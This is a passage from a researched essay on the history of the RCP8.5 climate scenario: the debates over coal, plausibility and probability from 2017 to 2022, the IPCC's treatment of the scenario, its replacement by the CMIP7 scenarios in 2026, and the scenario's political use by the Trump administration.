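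Roger Pielke Jr., a prominent critic of how researchers use RCP8.5, puts most of the blame on the separation of social and economic assumptions from climate inputs. He calls it a "fateful mistake" in *Climate science is about to make a huge mistake*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The separation certainly made those assumptions easy to ignore, but anyone could read them in the open-access paper by Riahi and colleagues. Ignorance also can't explain Schneider's essay, since he knew the SRES scenarios as well as almost anyone outside the team. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) also blame a failure of science to correct itself.

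RCP8.5's large signal was convenient for modellers, which explains its heavy use more than its name. The order in which the IPCC wanted the pathways run, and its demand that they be widely separated, are direct evidence that modellers wanted strong contrasts. Hausfather adds that modellers kept using RCP8.5 for consistency with earlier work. These were good scientific reasons, and a modeller who acted on them could still describe the pathway correctly. But modellers' choices filled the literature with RCP8.5 results, so later authors who needed a no-policy case found far more material on it than on any middle pathway.

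The name was also more believable at the time than it would later seem, because emissions had grown fast in the 2000s. Hausfather thinks that unabated growth in coal may have been a reasonable assumption in 2010. Van Vuuren agrees that RCP8.5 was more plausible when he and his colleagues developed it than in 2019, by which time solar and wind prices had fallen much faster than expected and several countries had adopted climate policies. A reader in 2011 who took "business as usual" as a forecast misunderstood Riahi and colleagues, but would have found little in the recent emissions data to reveal the mistake.

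## The argument over RCP8.5, 2017 to 2022

RCP8.5 had looked believable partly because China's coal production was growing with no sign of stopping, but production began to fall after reaching 2.8 times its 1999 level in 2013. From 2017 critics argued that the world might not have enough usable coal to follow the pathway, and later that existing policies already pointed to much lower emissions. Some defenders disputed these claims directly. Others replied that the world could become very hot without emissions as high as RCP8.5, which is true but does not contradict the critics.

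### Whether there was enough coal

In 2013, Justin Ritchie was a teaching assistant at the University of British Columbia. While looking for assignments for his students, he noticed that coal use in business-as-usual scenarios began to climb around 2040. Trying to explain this led to his doctoral research with Hadi Dowlatabadi, according to BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017).

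Modellers generally assumed that energy demand would keep growing, oil and gas would run short, and coal would fill the gap. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, traced this confidence in coal to the reserve-to-production ratio, the number of years reserves would last at the current rate of mining. The ratio had once been above 300 years, so modellers could treat coal as virtually unlimited.

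By 2014 the ratio had fallen below 100, because mining had sped up and estimated reserves had shrunk. Burning all the coal that geologists counted as reserves in the late 1980s would have released more than 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon. Modern estimates put the figure below 400 billion. RCP8.5 emits about 2,000 billion tonnes over the century, so the world's coal reserves could supply at most a fifth of that.

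Reserves include only the coal that is worth mining, and economists usually expect higher prices to turn more of the coal in the ground into reserves. Oil and gas companies do look for more as they use up what they have. A 1997 theory called "learning by extracting" applied the same idea to coal, on the grounds that miners get better with practice and poorer seams then become worth mining. The boom after 2000 was a good test of this theory. Coal prices and production both doubled, but reserves fell by about 15 per cent.

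Up to four-fifths of the decline was coal that the industry had mined and not replaced. The rest had other causes, such as better information. When the U.S. Geological Survey accounted for land use, modern technology and pollution rules, it found that companies in some regions could mine less than half of the original estimate, and only 10 per cent economically. Better machines can also reduce reserves because they work only in simple seams, and they contributed to a 90 per cent cut in Germany's estimate.

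Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, concluded that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and should be neither a research priority nor a benchmark for policy. The world mined 150 exajoules of coal in 2016. In 2100, it mines 500 in the Fifth Assessment Report's median no-policy scenario and 1,760 in the highest scenario. They also criticized SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5 in a newer set of scenarios called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). SSP5-8.5 reaches a similar forcing with fewer but richer people, each of whom uses 3.3 times as much energy in 2100 as the average person did in 2016. Pielke (2017), in *Roger Pielke Jr.: the politics of unlikely climate scenarios*, called the study "hugely significant".

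The coal evidence is a stronger argument against using RCP8.5 as a baseline than against considering it possible. It shows that the modellers' reason for expecting a return to coal did not hold up when prices rose. But coal that is unprofitable to mine today is still in the ground. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi cite an estimate that gasifying coal underground could expand reserves by up to 300 per cent. They thought this unlikely, since engineers first proposed the idea in 1868 and have never shown that it works for long in deep seams.

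Some defenders of RCP8.5 conceded that it assumes an unrealistic amount of coal burning. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* accepts this but argues that coal is only one way to reach the same greenhouse gas concentrations. Land clearing and gas flaring at oil wells also add to them, and the models that produce emissions pathways handle both poorly. This is a reasonable defence of RCP8.5 as an input to climate models, which need only the concentrations, but an economist who uses it as a no-policy baseline still has to explain where the emissions come from.

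### Five degrees or three

On 29 January 2020 *Nature* published a commentary by Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading". They objected to presenting a worst case as the most likely outcome. Global coal use appeared at the time to have peaked, whereas RCP8.5 required it to grow several times over. Hausfather and Peters estimated that existing government policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with about 5°C under RCP8.5.

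They also said how likely the scenarios were, which the SRES team had refused to do. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium reproduces their chart, which labels SSP5-8.5 "highly unlikely", an average no-policy scenario with 4°C of warming "unlikely", and a path to about 3°C under current policies "likely".

Scientific American's *The Worst Climate Scenarios May No Longer Be the Most Likely* reports Hausfather and Peters's concern that RCP8.5 makes climate targets look harder to reach than they are. Keeping warming well below 2°C from a baseline of 5°C means preventing more than 3°C of warming, and the costs of doing so might seem exorbitant. From a baseline of 3°C, it means preventing only a little over 1°C.

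Only part of the gap between 5 and 3°C reflects a change in the world. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, the median no-policy scenario at the time of the RCPs led to a forcing of about 7 watts per square metre and roughly 4°C of warming, compared with about 4.5°C for RCP8.5 and 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5. Moving to the current-policy figure of 3°C would therefore have lowered an estimate based on the median by about 1°C and one based on SSP5-8.5 by 1.7°C. The extra 0.7°C comes from starting near the top of the range.

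Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, doubted that the label "business as usual" mattered much. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, proposed judging a criticism by how much rewriting it would require, from editing a sentence or two to redoing every paper from scratch. He was happy for researchers to drop the label, as the IPCC had already suggested, but thought the change "just not very substantive".

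Schmidt's scale is useful, but the result varies by paper. A study of rainfall in a world 4°C warmer would need only a change of wording, but one that measures the benefit of climate policy against RCP8.5 would need a new baseline. That could change its result a great deal, as in the earlier example of the coastal city.

### Emissions to date and the problem of land use

In *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C of warming by 2100* (2022), Pielke, Matthew Burgess and Ritchie selected the IPCC scenarios whose growth in emissions from fossil fuels and industry most closely matched observations from 2005 to 2020 and the International Energy Agency's projections to 2050. These scenarios gave between 2 and 3°C of warming by 2100, with a median of 2.2°C. The method is good at identifying scenarios that have already diverged from observed emissions, but it is a weaker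 guide to 2100 because scenarios that agree until 2050 can separate afterwards. The researchers did not claim that their selection covered every possible future.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy had also used the agency's projections, in a 2020 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and had argued for RCP8.5. They added up carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 and found that RCP8.5 was within 1 per cent of the actual total to 2020, closer than any other RCP. It was also the best match for 2030, both under policies already in force and under those that governments had announced. In *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, a statement by their institute, the Woodwell Climate Research Center, they said, "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it".

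The case for RCP8.5 was weaker for 2050. By then, according to a summary by TABLE, a platform for debate about food systems, both energy projections fell midway between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5, the pathway with the next highest total. Schwalm and his co-authors preferred RCP8.5 because thawing permafrost and changing forest fires could release additional carbon that the projections did not include.

Hausfather and Peters replied in the same journal that projected emissions for both 2030 and 2050 were closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6 than to RCP8.5. The two sides disagreed mainly about emissions from land use, especially from clearing forests. Schwalm and his colleagues had included a high estimate of these emissions and assumed they would rise, whereas the RCPs assume they will fall. Hausfather and Peters objected that the result relied heavily on a very uncertain number.

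An invented example shows how the choice can decide the result. The figures are fifteen-year totals in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| | Fossil fuels | Land use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pathway | 540 | 45 | 585 |
| Middle pathway | 510 | 30 | 540 |
| What happened | 520 | 65 | 585 |

The middle pathway fits fossil fuel emissions better than the high one, missing by 10 instead of 20, but the high pathway matches total emissions exactly. If the true figure for land use is 35 instead of 65, the total falls to 555 and the middle pathway fits that better too. Such an error is hard to rule out because statisticians can estimate fossil emissions from fuel sales, but nobody directly measures emissions from cleared forests.

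Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy answered that carbon dioxide in the air matters regardless of its source, and that RCP8.5 was also the closest match to measured concentrations. They added that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected. This is a good argument for using RCP8.5 to describe the atmosphere up to now, but it does not show that emissions will keep following the pathway. RCP8.5 may have matched the total only because it included too much fossil carbon and too little carbon from land. Its emissions after 2050 depend on a huge expansion of coal, and today's high emissions from land clearing are not evidence that coal use will grow that much.

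A match within 1 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a running total responds slowly when annual emissions change course. Suppose the imaginary world used earlier emits 10 billion tonnes of carbon in its first year and emissions grow by 2 per cent a year. Its total after fifteen years is 172.9 billion tonnes. If growth stops after the twelfth year, the total is still 171.4 billion, less than 1 per cent lower, even though annual emissions are now flat instead of growing by 2 per cent a year.

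The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium saw merit on both sides and thought RCP8.5 remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. It also noted that projected climate impacts over the next two decades are similar across the scenarios. A planner's choice of pathway therefore matters least in the near term, which is also when RCP8.5 is most suitable.

### How moderate emissions could lead to a very hot world

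The climate scientist Michael Mann disputed the figure of 3°C on the day the *Nature* commentary appeared. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, preferred a 2016 study by Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, which had a central estimate of 3.2°C under current policies and gave up to a 17 per cent chance of more than 4.1°C. He thought that even this study left out carbon-cycle feedbacks, by which warming causes land and oceans to release more greenhouse gases. He reported that the season's fires in Australia had released about twice as much carbon as the country's fossil fuels had in a year. He concluded that it was very difficult to rule out more than 4°C of warming under current policies.

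Mann's argument does not require emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. The warming that emissions cause depends on two uncertain steps, the first of which is the carbon cycle. If people emitted another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and all of it stayed in the air, the concentration of carbon dioxide would rise by 472 parts per million. If land and oceans absorbed half of it, the rise would be 236 parts per million, and if they absorbed only 30 per cent, it would be 330. The same emissions can therefore produce a concentration that modellers had associated with a higher pathway.

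The second step depends on climate sensitivity, which the IPCC judged in its Sixth Assessment Report was likely between 2.5 and 4.0°C and very likely between 2.0 and 5.0°C. If current policies lead to 3°C of warming at a sensitivity of 3°C, scaling in proportion gives 4°C of warming at a sensitivity of 4°C and 5°C at a sensitivity of 5°C. This somewhat overstates the effect by 2100, because a more sensitive climate takes longer to warm fully. Even so, a moderate pathway could lead to temperatures that many people associate with RCP8.5.

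In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024), Sarofim, Smith and colleagues calculated how often this might happen. They started with 10,000 equally likely futures produced by Resources for the Future, the Washington research institute that had published Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's 2016 paper. The institute had based these futures on experts' judgements of how population, economic output and emissions per unit of output would change. Sarofim and colleagues ran each future through a simple climate model with 1,001 different settings, about ten million runs in all.

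Their median forcing in 2100 was 5.1 watts per square metre, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.3 to 7.1. Median warming was 2.8°C, with an interval of 1.7 to 4.2°C. They also compared the chance of exceeding a scenario's emissions with the chance of exceeding the forcing level it is named after.

| Scenario | Chance of higher carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 | Chance of higher forcing in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
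| SSP3-7.0 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| SSP5-8.5 | 0.03% | 0.53% |

Forcing as high as 8.5 watts per square metre is improbable, but it is more than fifteen times as likely as emissions above those in SSP5-8.5. The difference comes largely from the carbon cycle and methane. Far more futures lie just below a high threshold than above it, so adding a source of uncertainty moves more of them above the threshold than below it.

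Sarofim and colleagues' results also indicate that almost all the runs that warm by more than 4.2°C have lower emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5. About 5 per cent of all runs warm by that much, but only 0.03 per cent of the futures have higher emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5. Even if every run of those futures were that hot, they would account for fewer than one in a hundred of the hot runs. These figures support Hausfather and Peters on emissions and Mann on temperature.

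Estimates of the probability vary widely with the method. Schwalm and his colleagues cited a 2018 study in which Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus estimated a 35 per cent chance of emissions exceeding those in RCP8.5 by the end of the century. That is more than a thousand times the chance that Sarofim and colleagues found for the similar SSP5-8.5. The 2018 study dealt mainly with uncertainty in economic growth. Fast growth produces very high emissions only if emissions per dollar fall slowly, and Resources for the Future had asked its experts about both growth and emissions per dollar. Such estimates also depend on whether they allow for future climate policy.

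A gap this large is awkward for anyone who wants official probabilities for emissions. It was also awkward for Schwalm and his colleagues, who argued that nobody can quantify a scenario's likelihood. They concluded that RCP8.5 could not be misleading, because nobody can check it against emissions that have not happened yet. They were right that a scenario makes no prediction that could fail. But Hausfather and Peters had criticised people for calling RCP8.5 "business as usual", which does suggest a prediction.

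### Uses for an unlikely pathway

Bob Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, said RCP8.5 was still worth running because researchers want to know how their models behave in a world 5°C warmer. Climate models seldom run past 2100, so the practical way to find out is to use a pathway that reaches 5°C by then. RCP8.5's strong signal also makes differences between models easier to see.

Studies that report climate damage by degree of warming need climate model runs at least as hot as the highest warming level they cover. Sarofim and colleagues warn that with some methods researchers cannot extrapolate beyond the highest scenario. A very high pathway can therefore be useful even if nobody expects its emissions, as long as readers know that the year attached to each result is arbitrary.

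The hottest runs for 2100 may also describe a later period. Sarofim and colleagues put the chance of exceeding 8.5 watts per square metre at 6.9 per cent by 2150 and 20 per cent by 2300, because emissions may continue after 2100 and natural feedbacks take time. But a simulated climate for 2100 is an imperfect substitute for a real one in 2150, because sea level, for example, depends on how long the warmth has lasted as well as how warm it is.

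The Center for Progressive Reform defends using RCP8.5 for local planning. Global models divide the Earth into large cells, so researchers have to add local detail by "downscaling", and different methods can give quite different results for the same place. A town may therefore face extremes under a moderate pathway that a downscaled model shows only under a high one. Few planners have the resources to run every combination of pathway, model and method. The Center suggests using RCP8.5 as a stress test, since a bridge or power line that survives it will probably survive milder conditions, and a failure may show planners where to strengthen the structure.

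Whether to build for the stress test is a separate decision, which depends, as with the town's storm drains, on what the protection costs and how likely the damage is. Sarofim and colleagues chose a 1 per cent chance as their threshold for a high-end scenario that matters to policy, and accepted that others would choose differently. They mention experts who recommended accepting no more than a one in a million annual risk of a large radioactive release from a nuclear plant, and people who leave their umbrella at home if the chance of rain is below 10 per cent.

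Hausfather and Peters could accept most of these uses. According to the Center, they advised researchers either to drop RCP8.5 or to label it an unlikely worst case, and it is sensible to use a worst case in a stress test. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had gone further and wanted researchers to stop prioritizing RCP8.5. A new high scenario with somewhat lower emissions could serve many of the same purposes, but researchers would have to repeat years of climate runs.

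### The Sixth Assessment Report

In 2021, in the first volume of its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC described the likelihood of pathways as high as RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 as "considered low in light of recent developments in the energy sector". Sarofim and colleagues quote this passage.

The IPCC's volume on cutting emissions, published in 2022, included a correction to the use of "business as usual" for RCP8.5. Keywan Riahi, whose 2011 paper had used the phrase, was a lead author of the chapter. He and his colleagues wrote that high-end scenarios could be "very useful to explore high-end risks", but were not typical projections of business as usual and "should therefore not be presented as such".

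In 2000 the IPCC declined to call any of its scenarios more or less likely than the others. The 2021 sentence departed from that practice by saying that the likelihood of the scenarios at the top of the range was considered "low". The departure was limited. The IPCC defines probability ranges for terms such as "likely" and "very likely", but not for "low". The sentence also does not say who considered the likelihood low, and it does not rank the scenarios below the top. Elsewhere in the same assessment, the IPCC described itself as "neutral with regard to the assumptions underlying the scenarios". The two statements are compatible if the first reports what researchers thought and the second declines to endorse any scenario, but few readers would draw that distinction.

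There was a reasonable case for labelling only the extreme scenario. Authors who could never agree on the odds of a middling future may still agree that one extreme has become improbable, particularly given falling costs and new policies. Schenk and Lensink had recommended verbal labels of this kind in 2007, for much the same reason. But such a label does not help a reader choose between SSP2-4.5 and SSP3-7.0, which differ by 2.5 watts per square metre, and that choice mattered more to many planners.

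The IPCC kept the likelihood of a pathway separate from the likelihood of an outcome. It showed the risks for each emissions pathway at low, middle and high climate sensitivity, so readers could see how hot the world might get even if emissions were moderate. The IPCC also defined "low-likelihood, high impact outcomes" as those whose probability is low or poorly known but whose effects could be very large. It said these may be "material risks" even though they are not the most likely result.

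Critics noticed that the IPCC went on using results from a scenario it considered unlikely. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, complained in *IPCC Report Relies on RCP 8.5 Despite Determining It a Low Likelihood* that emissions in the International Energy Agency's projections for 2050 were less than half of those in RCP8.5. It also argued, confusing a baseline with a forecast, that RCP8.5 no longer counted as a no-policy scenario because most countries now had climate policies. The complaint about the use of RCP8.5 is stronger where a reader would take a damage estimate for a prediction, and weaker where the IPCC was describing what happens at a given temperature. Modellers had run SSP5-8.5 for the assessment before the IPCC commented on its likelihood, and it remained in their standard set until the 2026 replacement described in *On the death of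 RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026).

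## The replacement of RCP8.5 and its political use, 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill et al., 2026) set out seven scenarios for the next round of climate model runs. None has emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. Keywan Riahi, whose team had built RCP8.5, was one of the paper's 44 authors. Less than six weeks later, President Trump presented the change as an admission that climate projections had been wrong.

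### Seven scenarios named for their emissions

CMIP7 is the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that researchers can compare the results. The project is part of the World Climate Research Programme. The IPCC assesses the results but does not design the scenarios.

The previous scenarios started from observations up to 2015, so several of the years they projected had already passed when the IPCC relied on them in 2021. The new scenarios match observed emissions up to 2023. Their names now refer only to the course of emissions, not to radiative forcing.

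The figures below are from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, for which Hausfather (2026) ran the final emissions data through a simple climate model with 841 different settings. Emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Warming is relative to 1850–1900, with a 90 per cent range in brackets.

| Scenario | Assumption | Emissions in 2100 | Total, 2024 to 2100 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
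| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6 to 4.4) |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then deep cuts | −1 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1 to 4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | −9 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7 to 3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | −9 | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3 to 2.7) |
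| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale removal of carbon dioxide | −25 | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2 to 2.5) |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1 to 2.5) |

In the same model, SSP5-8.5 leads to 4.7°C of warming, with total emissions of about 7,600 billion tonnes, twice those of High. The highest scenarios in the three previous sets, A1FI, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming, so the new set is the first in which the top of the range has dropped. The bottom has risen slightly because emissions did not start falling in 2020, as the lowest of the older scenarios had assumed they would. Warming in Very Low peaks at about 1.8°C around the middle of the century.

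These temperatures are provisional because runs of the large climate models have only begun. The scenarios' emissions also changed during 2026. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) compares the final versions with the placeholders that accompanied the April paper and finds that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up to 2100 is about a fifth lower in both High and Medium. Projected warming barely changed, so changes in land use, other gases, aerosols or the climate calculation must have offset the reduction.

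### The end of the no-policy baseline

All 40 SRES scenarios and RCP8.5 excluded climate policy, but none of the seven new scenarios excludes it. A writer on RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, explains that society has already acted, "and so 'business' is no longer 'usual'". The Medium scenario includes only the policies that governments were carrying out in 2025 and leaves out their Paris Agreement pledges unless a policy backs them up.

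High describes a world in which nationalism and regional conflict lead governments to abandon climate policy, raise trade barriers and return to fossil fuels. Renewable energy might stop getting cheaper because the materials for solar panels and batteries become scarce. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is "clearly" neither a business-as-usual scenario nor the no-policy reference for the other six. Their predecessors gave a similar warning about RCP8.5 in 2010, but the warning about High appears in the scenario's own description, where users are more likely to see it.

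Analysts can use Medium to measure the effect of new policies, which is what most governments need when they consider a further step, but not the effect of existing policies, because Medium already includes them. Comparing Medium with High doesn't isolate the effect of existing policies either, because High's annual emissions in 2100 are 21 billion tonnes greater partly as a result of trade barriers and slower technical progress.

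The organisers also chose the story behind High for a reason that had little to do with likelihood. The modelling teams tried one version with fast economic growth and another with rivalry between regions. Emissions were similar in both, though often slightly higher with fast growth. The organisers preferred regional rivalry because a divided world would find it harder to adapt, which makes the scenario more useful to impact researchers. Those researchers had asked for a vulnerable population in RCP8.5 for much the same reason.

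One technical change addresses an argument Michael Mann made in 2020. In earlier rounds, every climate model received the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so the runs left out uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans would absorb. Models that can simulate the carbon cycle will now receive emissions and calculate the concentrations. If warming causes forests and soils to release more carbon, the effect will appear in the projected temperatures under the Medium scenario, and researchers won't need to use a higher pathway to represent it.

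### What "plausible" means

The SRES team called its scenarios "equally sound", which was a judgement about how it had built them. Van Vuuren and colleagues require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood" of occurring. This is a claim about probability, although they give no number.

Van Vuuren and colleagues define plausibility in a separate box. They call a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to matter for the purposes of the exercise. A plausible scenario should have a causal path to its outcome that fits current knowledge of nature and society. For scenarios with deep emissions cuts, they also consider whether the cuts are feasible, using the IPCC's tests for technological, economic, institutional and other constraints. They acknowledge that plausibility is ultimately "a subjective judgment".

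Van Vuuren and colleagues declined to give the scenarios probabilities. Other researchers had recently published probabilistic emissions projections, but Van Vuuren and colleagues thought these depended on choices and judgements "not widely shared across the community". The SRES team had made the same argument from disagreement in 2000. Van Vuuren and colleagues did expect people to consider High and Very Low less likely than the scenarios between them, because those two are designed to be near the limits of what is plausible. They also warned that Medium is not the "most likely" scenario, and left the question of likelihood to later research.

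Readers therefore get a partial ranking. Emissions like those in SSP5-8.5 are too improbable to include, High and Very Low are probably less likely than the rest, and the other five are unranked. This is more than SRES offered, and the authors don't have to agree on how likely the middle scenarios are. But it doesn't help a planner choose between Medium and Medium-to-Low, whose warming in 2100 differs by 0.6°C.

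The lack of a threshold matters most at the top of the range. Sarofim and colleagues had estimated a 0.03 per cent chance that emissions in 2100 would exceed those in SSP5-8.5, and a 1.2 per cent chance for SSP3-7.0, the next highest of the older scenarios. The High scenario lies well below SSP3-7.0, so on their figures the chance of exceeding it would be greater than 1.2 per cent. Most people would probably call a 0.03 per cent chance negligible for climate planning, but a dam designer might not dismiss a 2 or 3 per cent chance. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that the future could fall outside their range.

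The team calls the old high emissions implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions trends. It cites the 2020 commentary by Hausfather and Peters in support and does not calculate a probability. It does not list the shortage of coal as a reason, and the new High scenario still partly has that problem. High burns considerably more fossil fuel than known reserves contain, though less than estimates of everything in the ground. Its plausibility also depends on the assumption that climate change does not damage the economy. The team assumed this in every scenario so that impact researchers would not count the damage twice, but the assumption makes High seem more plausible to a greater degree than the other scenarios, because the economy may not grow as projected in a world that warms by 3.3°C.

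### How much of the fall is progress

In *On the death of RCP8.5*, published on 18 May 2026, Hausfather and colleagues tried to work out how much of the lower range was due to changes in the world. RCP8.5 led to about 1.7°C more warming than the placeholder version of Medium, which reached 2.8°C. They rejected the 1.7°C difference as a measure of progress because RCP8.5 had always been a worst case.

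They started instead from the average of the no-policy baselines in the IPCC's 2022 database, which leads to about 3.5°C. Subtracting 2.8°C gives 0.7°C of avoided warming, or 0.6°C with the final figure of 2.9°C for Medium.

The estimate of avoided warming depends heavily on which baselines are averaged. Hausfather and colleagues note that the 2022 database probably understates the warming the world was heading for in 2011, because some of its scenarios already include cheaper clean energy. When the RCPs were developed, the median no-policy scenario led to roughly 4°C, which would put the avoided warming at a little over 1°C. Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows national policies, lowered its projection by 1°C, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

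An average of published scenarios also has the same weakness as Wigley and Raper's equal weights, because extra model runs can shift it. Hausfather and colleagues concede that nobody can know where the world would have gone, and their 0.7°C is best read as a rough correction to an exaggerated 1.7°C. Their main point, that much of the apparent improvement comes from starting with an extreme scenario, holds for any reasonable choice of average.

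The top of a range can also fall even if nobody made a mistake. In an interview for FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026), Van Vuuren compared the scenarios to estimates of a driver's arrival time. At the start of the trip she should allow for a traffic jam, but once she has covered half the distance on clear roads, the latest plausible arrival time is earlier. Similarly, suppose the imaginary world emits 10 billion tonnes of carbon this year, and analysts consider growth of up to 2 per cent a year plausible. Annual emissions on the highest path reach 18.1 billion tonnes in thirty years. If emissions instead stay flat for the first fifteen years, and analysts still consider 2 per cent growth plausible after that, the highest path reaches only 13.5 billion tonnes in the same final year.

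### Whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible

Roger Pielke Jr. rejects this account because he thinks RCP8.5 was implausible from the beginning. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he compares the scenario to a projection of his son's height. His son grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16, and at that rate would have been nine feet tall by 28. Nobody would credit a doctor's treatment when he stopped growing. Pielke thinks modellers mistakenly extrapolated in the same way when they projected the coal boom of the 2000s through to 2100, and that people who now credit climate policy are inventing an alternative history.

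The fall in coal reserves during the boom supports part of this. An article from the American Enterprise Institute, where Pielke works, adds that coal use per person had long been flat but rises sixfold by 2100 in the scenario family behind SSP5-8.5. It also says Hausfather and Peters turned Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's criticism of a faulty theory into a story about progress.

But the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hausfather and colleagues write that a tripling of emissions by 2100, as in RCP8.5, "may never have been particularly plausible even back in 2011". They maintain only that a doubling was possible then and that the world has moved away from it. Chris Smith, who helped write the new scenarios, goes further, telling Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was not an implausible future in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future".

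Solar power is another case where faulty assumptions and policy progress are hard to separate. RCP8.5 wrongly assumed that renewables would get cheaper slowly. Hausfather and colleagues attribute the fall in solar costs partly to decades of government action, from American research in the 1970s to German and Japanese subsidies and later Chinese investment. If they are right, the assumption failed partly because governments acted. Pielke's analogy leaves out this effect of policy, because the boy in it would stop growing regardless of what his doctor did.

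The two sides also give different accounts of the label's history. Riahi told the Associated Press that RCP8.5 "was never a likely case". In *Not the Droids You are Looking For*, Pielke responds by asking why nobody objected when RCP8.5 became the only baseline. Richard Moss and his colleagues did object in 2010, but few users seem to have noticed. Riahi's statement is consistent with the scenario's high percentile, though his own 2011 paper called it a "business as usual" case. Pielke has the stronger argument about how people used RCP8.5, and Riahi about what its developers intended.

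### Who decides what is plausible

Plausibility is a subjective judgement with no numerical threshold, so it matters who makes it. Pielke, in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, estimates that about 200 people at some fifteen institutions develop these scenarios. Of 64 people involved in the new set, he found that 21 had co-written at least one of the main papers on the RCPs and SSPs. Of the 29 people who created the scenario dataset, 16 work at two institutes, one in Austria and one in Germany. One contributing institution is in China and two are in Africa.

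Pielke contrasts this with the rules for official advisers. A committee that advises a U.S. federal agency must publish a charter, announce its meetings and have a balanced membership. The European Food Safety Authority checks its experts' financial interests before each meeting. Pielke found no charter for the body that selects the scenarios, no published procedure for choosing its members and no standard declarations of interest. He alleges no wrongdoing. The panel that runs CMIP had itself reported in March 2025 that the project needed more consistent governance.

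Pielke's claim that the public had no chance to comment is wrong. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe two webinars in 2023, a review by about 80 advisers, an open review in May 2024 and a further public review at the journal. They also enlarged their steering committee to represent more regions and disciplines. But an open review does not show who made the final choices or what interests they had to declare, so most of Pielke's complaint stands. His complaint is about procedure and gives no reason to think the scenarios are too high or too low.

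Continuity also has an advantage, because the people who built RCP8.5 know best why it went wrong. The explicit warning about the High scenario suggests that they learned from it. But a group that has produced several generations of scenarios may also share habits that outsiders would question. Van Vuuren suspected this in 2008, when he saw how closely published emissions estimates clustered.

### The executive order and the president's post

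American officials had turned against RCP8.5 before the new scenarios appeared. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a plan for a second Trump term that urged the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios" based on RCP8.5. In May 2025 the White House issued an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which listed the use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science under the previous administration. *Factcheck*, a Carbon Brief article by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), reproduces the passage.

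Most of what the order states about the pathway is defensible. It describes RCP8.5 as a worst case that relies on burning more coal than is estimated to be recoverable. It adds that scientists have warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading", as Hausfather and Peters did in 2020. But the only use of the pathway that the passage describes is to assess the effects of a "higher" warming scenario, which is a legitimate use as long as readers know what the scenario represents.

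Later in 2025, according to FactCheck.org, the Department of Energy went further by releasing a report to support rescinding the endangerment finding, the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases in the United States. More than 85 scientists objected that the report treated high-end scenarios as failed predictions to argue that people had exaggerated the risks of climate change. When the Environmental Protection Agency rescinded the finding in February 2026, it said it no longer relied on the department's report, which had made the argument about RCP8.5, because of concerns that commenters had raised.

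On 16 May 2026 Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on his social network and claimed that the "United Nations TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House amplified the post. Several newspapers and websites then repeated claims that the IPCC had developed RCP8.5 or had quietly changed its scenarios.

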